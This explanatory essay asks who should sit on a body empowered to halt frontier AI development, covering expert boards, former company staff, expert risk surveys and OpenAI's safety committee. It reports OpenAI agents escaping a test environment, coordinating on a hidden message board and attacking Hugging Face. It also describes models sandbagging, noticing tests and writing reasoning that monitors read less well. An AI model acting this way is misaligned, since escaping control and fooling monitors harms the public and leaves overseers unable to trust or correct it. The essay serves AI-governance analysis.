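# Who should sit on a body with the power to halt frontier AI development

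## What a body with power to halt AI development is, and who might sit on it

A halting body is a group of named people whose decision can stop work on a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The companies that train these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. A halt is a binding order that stops a training run, an internal use or a release until stated conditions are met. In a hard case, a test partway through training might turn up evidence that a model may be dangerous, and a few people would have some days to decide whether to stop the training.

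Something close to this happened at OpenAI in August 2026. After a few days of tests on Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out that it had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in OpenAI's risk policy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. It was still holding back its largest planned run on 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In that account, the company described great cost and delays to its research but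 did not name anyone who had made the decision. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any part of development over safety. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the US government knew of the delay because OpenAI chose to tell it.

### Four powers

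Discussions of AI oversight tend to conflate four powers that differ greatly in strength. Evaluators examine a model and report what they find. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors for this by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Auditors can embarrass a company but cannot overrule it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, make the same complaint about the evaluators whom Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised to let into his company. They point out that a bank supervisor can freeze a product or block a dividend, while an evaluator working inside an AI company can only report. Advisers, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, go further and recommend what to do, but whoever gets the advice may ignore it.

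A body with the power to delay a release can keep a finished model from customers until the developer has fixed something. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a version of this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told reporters that the committee can request delays until certain safeguards are in place, but he would not say whether it had ever delayed a release (Fortune, 2025).

The power to stop training applies earlier, before any customer has seen the model. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before each frontier run of reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology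 press.

A halting body has binding power over releases, over training and internal use, or over all of these. A group that only evaluates or advises is not a halting body. The scope of the body's power matters because AI systems can cause harm before they are released. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions stop machines and software, reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested internally at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. A body with power only over releases would have had no release to block.

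### Where such a body can sit

The working examples are mostly inside companies, and they are limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found board-level oversight of risk at only three. One was OpenAI, whose policy lets the board reverse a decision by management. At most of the others, the chief executive keeps much of the control over whether a model goes ahead. As far as Rosenbacke and colleagues could tell, no company had described anyone outside it with the power to halt any of its work.

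Some national authorities can stop AI systems, but no country has a standing body whose job is to halt frontier training. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Regulators in China can suspend a service, state agencies in Vietnam can suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the head of any central agency in South Korea can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. These powers cover systems and services already in use, not models still in training. No AI-specific law in the United States lets anyone halt a running system.

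The closest current national example of a body with the power to halt AI development is the US Commerce Department, which has stopped a release using a law written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, the department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted for selected cyber-defenders. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but it has not passed.

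Other people have proposed a body with actual members. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which the United States runs a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Congress would set up a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal authority to permit or forbid the project's main steps. The board would decide low-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and graver ones by a supermajority, such as two thirds.

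Among bodies above national governments, the European Commission comes closest to having this power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision among the forty instruments that applies to the general-purpose model itself rather than the products people build on it. But the Commission's power covers only what is on the European market. No existing body could halt a training run across several countries, let alone worldwide.

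### Who might sit on it

A government or company might plausibly appoint people from five groups. Technical experts can read a safety case and find its flaws. Former staff of AI companies know how a training run works from day to day and where in a company warnings are likely to get lost. Government officials can give a decision legal force and answer for it to elected politicians. Ethicists and members of the public can speak for people who would bear a system's risks but have no stake in the company that built it. Including members from several countries would make it harder for one government to use a halt against its rivals, and perhaps easier to persuade those rivals to comply with one.

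The groups overlap, and a body could include members from more than one. The case for each group depends partly on which mistakes one most wants the body to avoid.

### Two ways to be wrong

A halting body can err by letting a dangerous project continue or by halting a safe one. Perez illustrates both errors with an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of one in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. But when anyone can press the button, someone can press it for no reason, and a sudden stop can injure riders.

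Failing to halt frontier AI development could lead to enormous harm, though the estimates are people's judgements, which nobody can check in advance. The swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

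The harm from halting a safe project is easier to overlook, because the people harmed may never find out. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, every month of needless delay would mean more deaths like that. A halt can also do immediate harm. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, the cyber-defenders who had been using Mythos 5 lost it along with everyone else. It is hard to tell from the public record whether that halt was a mistake. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do much the same.

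A body can lift a mistaken halt but cannot undo a catastrophe, which is a fair argument for short halts when the evidence is unclear. The argument is weaker if a pause lets someone else take a lead that nobody can win back, as the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, fears. Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause because China will not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters". So a good part of the disagreement about halting is over whether lost time is recoverable, which depends on rivals as much as on the model under test.

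There is only partial evidence on whether failing to halt a dangerous project is more common than wrongly halting a safe one. Perez used two AI models to code about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found that in 972 of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing: legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. These figures are weaker support for giving somebody the authority to halt frontier development than they first appear, because most of the incidents involve things like deepfakes and biased risk scores, which are very different from a frontier training run. Among the few incidents involving autonomous systems, the missing piece was usually technical. The figures also cannot show how the two errors compare, because they come from a catalogue of harms, where a safe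 project that somebody wrongly halted would hardly ever appear.

### What members need

Both errors become less likely if the members have four qualities. Competence is the ability to judge the evidence, including evidence a company presents in its own favour. Independence means having no money, career or loyalty at stake in the decision. Legitimacy means that the people who lose by a decision still accept the body's right to make it. Speed means deciding while the decision can still change the outcome.

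Making a body more independent can leave it with less expertise. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and kept his government post as a senior technical adviser. In that post, he is to withdraw from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company built the model, because of the conflict of interest. This keeps the government's testing independent of OpenAI, but it also means losing the judgement of someone who has spent years on the problem.

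Any group that has to meet will struggle to act quickly. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, the company expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. No board of outsiders will convene in that time. The 2025 proposal for a national project deals with this by letting any worried member of staff trigger an initial halt. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide on the basis of a safety case whether training resumed. Under this design, board members need to be available within days, and staff already on site handle the first minutes.

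### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. They worried that such research could speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

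The letter had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and 1,293 by mid-September. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signatories were a small minority of staff. One early count, using workforce numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, backed by a third party, but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

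Company leaders soon went further. The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei wrote in an essay that the industry must improve its models more slowly, but that this did not mean halting training. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

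The companies' records give some reason to doubt how far they would go by themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The employees asked for tools but did not say who should control them.

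## The case for technical experts

A halting body will usually have a safety case in front of it when it votes, and its members need to be able to judge that case to decide whether to halt development. Suppose a company reports that its new model refused to help with a cyberattack in every test. The model may be safe, but it may also have refused because it recognised the test, or deliberately performed worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the developer may have trained away the symptoms of a problem without fixing the problem. A specialist would ask how the testers had ruled out these other explanations, and would recognise a weak answer.

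A member without technical knowledge has to rely on someone else's judgment. Relying on the company lets it evaluate itself. Relying on the body's own staff is better, but then the member is only approving a decision the staff have made.

Judges and ministers rule on technical matters after hearing experts from both sides. A halting body may be unable to rely on such hearings, because it may have only days to decide and few outside critics will have had access to the model. This argument shows only that some members must be able to find the flaws in a safety case themselves. A board made up wholly of specialists would be justified only if non-specialists could do no better than guess which specialist to believe.

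### A board of experts with binding votes

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of this kind for a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). She wants civilians to lead the board because AGI, like nuclear energy, would have uses far beyond the military. The board's votes would bind the project, and its members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

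The board would vote at several checkpoints for each model: before pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of data; before post-training, which shapes how it behaves; before the project's own staff start using it; and whenever someone wants to give it new permissions, such as access to further systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, and work would continue only if a supermajority approved. If the team could not make the case, the project would stop there, whether the model was unsafe or nobody yet knew how to show that it was safe.

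The two-thirds rule puts the burden on the people who want to continue. On a five-member board, four members would have to say yes, so two could stop the project. Any worried employee could start a pause, but restarting training would also take a supermajority, so stopping would be much easier than starting again. The reversible decisions that need only a simple majority include approving a new way of testing models and changing what teams must report.

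Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety, partly because she worries about how much power a small board would hold. The board could forbid a training run, but it would have no say over how the government used its models for strategic ends or whether to negotiate with a rival country during a pause.

She designed all this for a state-controlled project, and it would not carry over easily to private companies. A state project with no domestic rivals can apply one set of limits to everybody. A board with authority over several companies would have to halt them all together or give a lead to those it didn't halt, and a company could challenge the order in court.

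The nuclear industry is a closer comparison. The five members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission make binding rules for commercial reactors, but the law doesn't require them to have particular qualifications, and they delegate much of the work to a staff of nearly 3,000. Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board must be recognised experts, but the Department of Energy can reject their recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AI body with the safety board's expertise and the commission's power.

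### The physicists who could only advise

She most wants to avoid the arrangement used in 1945, when the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group chaired by US Secretary of War Henry Stimson, advised the president on atomic energy and on using the bomb against Japan. Four Manhattan Project physicists, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, formed a scientific panel to advise the committee, but they were not members and nobody had to follow their recommendations. According to the Nuclear Museum, one reason for creating the panel was to appease scientists unhappy about the possible military use of the bomb.

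It did not appease them for long. On 2 June Compton briefed staff at the project's Chicago laboratory on the committee's findings. The briefing set off "a flurry of activity", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Nine days later seven of the laboratory's scientists completed *The Franck Report* (1945), which argued that only international control of atomic power could prevent an arms race. Compton attached a cover sheet criticising it. When James Franck, who chaired the group, tried to deliver the report, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. The Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it.

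Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that experts need full membership and binding votes. The episode supports this less than it seems to. Three of the committee's eight full members, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), were scientists or engineers. The four advisers also agreed with the committee, so giving them votes would probably have changed nothing. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, dated 16 June, they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

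The scientists who disagreed worked elsewhere and struggled to get a report to anyone who could act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would also let staff file a formal dissent if they thought the project was taking a dangerous course, which would have helped these scientists more than a binding vote for Oppenheimer. Dissenters could remain anonymous, with a colleague arguing their case. People outside the dissenter's chain of command would review the dissent, and the dissenter could appeal their decision.

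### Who counts as an expert

When Congress created the nuclear safety board, it could ask for "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" and expect people to know roughly who qualified. AI has no similarly recognizable group of experts. A professor with fifty papers on machine learning may never have thought about how a model could evade its overseers, and someone who specializes in that question may never have trained a large model.

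Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a publication record as a qualification. She cites an informal poll at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, in which many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". She would look for people who understand how AI could cause a catastrophe through loss of control or extreme misuse. Some of them work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or at independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She would also consider people who test and validate military technology, since much of the board's work would be checking other people's evidence.

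She supports this with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10 per cent replied. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew various technical ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Some 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

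Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages for five of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
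| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The gaps are large, but the group of safety researchers is tiny. It made up 9 per cent of the sample, which is about ten people at most, and probably seven, since all nine of its averages are exact multiples of one-seventh. Most of them came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also attended.

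Hastings-Woodhouse writes that familiarity with safety concepts "strongly" predicted how people saw the risk, but Field found a correlation of only −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the literature.

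This makes it awkward to choose which qualification board members should have. A government that requires knowledge of the safety literature will tend to get people who are already worried. If it selects people for their machine-learning papers instead, they will be closer to neutral on average, but many will be new to the central ideas of a safety case. The board also needs people who know standard machine-learning methods, and the safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less about these than the others did.

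### How far the experts disagree

Larger surveys of machine-learning researchers find more concern than the phrase "close to neutral" suggests. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at six leading venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, according to the *FAQ* by AI Impacts, which ran the survey.

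Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take an AI survey. He told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

A better reason to distrust the figures is that the same population gave very different answers to questions that meant nearly the same thing. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast put the chance at 50% by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. They caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting.

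People who specialise in AI risk give higher numbers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 of them, at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind, and published the 44 replies in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30 per cent chance that it would be because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Grace and colleagues, because a "drastically worse" future need not involve extinction. The range matters more here than the median, because it shows that a board made up entirely of safety specialists could still disagree widely about the risk. One respondent answered both questions with about 2 per cent, and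 another with 98 and 96.

The evidence about staff at frontier developers is thinner. Field's industry group could include any engineer working in AI, and none of Bensinger's respondents gave DeepMind as their employer. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that researchers at AI companies expect AGI sooner than academics do, but her source is a policy paper that Anthropic sent to the White House. The rest is mostly individual statements. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). People who speak publicly may not be typical of their colleagues.

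Newer surveys have not settled the matter. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But someone can put a 10 per cent chance on extinction and still worry more about criminals using AI next year. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities, because they think it hides how uncertain the field is.

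The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI advances rapidly up to 2030 and 2 per cent if it advances slowly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2030 was 1 per cent, even with rapid progress.

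Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts over three rounds and got answers that look far more alarming. According to a summary by Noetel, one of the team, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk a better than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. But their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, while the forecasting panel's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. The institute also found, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that within nine months its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact. Answers from 2021 or 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people think now.

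### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even perfect forecasts would not settle whether to halt a training run. Suppose a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe and a good chance of bringing forward cures for common diseases. Whether to go ahead depends on how much weight one gives to each outcome, and knowing how neural networks work gives nobody a better claim to decide that. The atomic scientists recognized this limit in their own expertise. Oppenheimer and the other advisers disclaimed any special competence in the political, social and military problems of atomic power. Franck's group disagreed with them about a great deal, but it too said in the preamble to the Franck Report that it did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy.

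One answer is to have a legislature decide how much risk is acceptable and the experts judge only whether a system is within that limit. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a limit of this kind from nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. A hundred reactors that only just met this limit would have about one meltdown a century between them. Voters can debate whether that is tolerable without knowing any reactor physics, which leaves engineers to check only whether a design meets the limit.

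But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not Congress, set that figure in a 1986 statement of safety goals. Hastings-Woodhouse would likewise have her board set the acceptable level of risk from AI, even though this is the least technical decision in the process and she otherwise confines the board to technical ones. She herself cites a 1983 National Research Council report that separates describing a risk from deciding what to do about it, and she assigns risk estimation to a separate team. Congress could set the limits instead with little change to the rest of her design, although legislators may be reluctant to vote for any stated chance of mass death.

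The harder problem is measurement. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have nothing comparable. Suppose the law allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model would do something catastrophic when given a certain kind of task, and the developer ran 1,000 trials without a failure. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. Here that is 3 in 1,000, thirty times the limit. The developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, all resembling real use, and no number would be enough if the model could distinguish trials from real use.

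Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so her rules would probably lead to pauses. Unless the board refuses everything, its members will have to use their own judgement where evidence is missing. The vote then depends on whether the government appointed people who think like the respondent who answered 2 per cent or the one who answered 98 per cent.

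Having legislators set limits and specialists test for them works better when testers can observe whether a limit has been crossed. A legislature could forbid the release of any model able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon from start to finish, and specialists could test for that. They would still have to watch for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, but they would agree on what they were looking for. No comparable test exists for whether a model will escape human control a year after it starts work.

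Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there is no clear line between technical and strategic decisions, because worry about competitors could change how much risk a member will tolerate, even without the member noticing. A member who believes that a rival country is three months behind may accept an ambiguous test result more readily. This influence would be easier to spot if each member recorded a risk estimate before the board discussed whether the project should go ahead.

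## The case for former staff of AI companies

An ambiguous test result is easier to interpret for someone who has worked at the company that produced it. An outside specialist can find the gaps in a safety case, but a former employee may also know that the team had four days to do two weeks of work, or that the one experiment with inconvenient results was reported in a different document.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026 made this case in a letter to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that "those of us who work on safety see risks before anyone else" and called researchers inside the company "a frontline defense against things going wrong". They had just lost their jobs and were defending their own conduct, but the events of summer 2026 partly support their claim.

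### What insiders know

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reconstructed how the company's AI agents came to attack Hugging Face. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents with separate tasks exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. Staff patched it, wiping the message board in the process, and resumed testing three days later.

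Staff made the key choice in this case when they judged that a test could continue, and no formal decision to train or release a model was involved. Someone who has worked on such a team knows that people make these choices in incident reports and chat threads and would ask to see those records, whereas an outsider might never think to read the report on a crashed server.

Insiders also know which reassuring results are fragile. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company later acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A report that they had raised no alarm would have been true but uninformative, so a good first question is whether the monitors were running. Even when they are, one model's written reasoning may reveal less than the last model's, which makes the absence of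 alarms weaker evidence of safety. Tomek Korbak had been looking for the cause of such a decline in OpenAI's Astra models. According to the three researchers, Mikita Balesni was among the first to notice that AI systems were becoming aware of being tested.

Practice can also differ from written procedures. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Anyone who had read only the procedures would have assumed that the review came first. Campbell did not think that model was very dangerous, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the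 technology gets more powerful".

Outside directors may not hear about a launch in advance. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, said in a podcast excerpted in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also accused Sam Altman of withholding information for years. Toner was on the losing side of that year's fight between Altman and the board, so her account is not neutral. Still, a member with friends at the company might have heard sooner.

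Insiders can overlook problems they have grown used to. The people who saw the message board in May had plenty of inside knowledge, but one OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that some staff had got used to them. A newcomer might have been more alarmed.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member, according to the founding notice from OpenAI (2024). That September Altman left it and the committee gained the power to delay launches. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, listed four members:

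- Zico Kolter, the chair, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

None of them had worked for OpenAI, though Kolter knew its founders and attended its launch party in 2015. The committee still had four members in November 2025, and Inside Philanthropy also lists D'Angelo as a member. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 probably brought the total to five, but the announcement names only him and Kolter.

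The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation rather than to the company, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit business with a stated public mission). Just before Christiano joined, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. If the committee's other members have not changed, three of its five members are directors of the company whose releases the committee can stop.

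OpenAI set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee in commitments it made in October 2025, when it wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

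Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee was largely keeping powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The commitments mainly made those powers harder to ignore or quietly remove. The chair cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also warn California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

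Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, saw a "pretty active role" for the committee in the deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It's unclear whether that role extends to stopping training. The committee oversees safety practices in development and deployment, and OpenAI promised it a contractual right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security", which could include starting a training run. But the commitments explicitly mention halting only releases, and OpenAI has not published the contract.

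The committee has used its power at least twice. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He had declined to discuss this in 2025. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cite, the committee's requests for more information had also delayed other models, and nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. The dates and reasons are not public. In September 2026, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), but the company presented that as its own choice.

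The two delays weaken the case for insiders a little, because the members who requested them had never worked at OpenAI. The delays don't show whether the committee let through other models it should have delayed. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, apparently as the first former OpenAI employee on the committee. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit from which the evaluator METR later split off. He also served on Anthropic's oversight body until he joined the US government in 2024,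 according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

News reports differed on his new position and his government job. Axios's *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* placed him on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, and described his government job in the past tense. Financial News reported that he had left the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. According to the Foundation, he is a director of the Foundation only, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and remains a senior technical adviser at the center.

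Christiano's seat appears to fulfil a promise to Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. Christiano arrived about seven weeks before the deadline. California's slightly different version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano.

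Christiano's promise to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations covers only his government work. The Foundation announced no matching recusal at OpenAI. He may have learned confidential information about other developers' models in his government job, and some of it could be valuable to OpenAI. The Foundation did not disclose whether he holds any OpenAI shares from his time there.

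In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including his former employer OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

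He also asked the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment should not reassure people much until the committee discloses more about what it does.

### What could compromise a former employee

The most obvious problem is that former staff may still own shares in the company they left. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, owns millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares and has sold more than $10 million worth, according to Lopatto and Field. He still works there, but someone who left with a similar holding could lose a lot of money by voting to halt OpenAI's work and might gain by halting a competitor's. A rule could deal with this by making members sell their shares before they take their seats.

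Members who sell their shares in a company may still have close friends there. Christiano lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI, according to Financial News. Years of such closeness would probably affect how a member judged a company's explanations.

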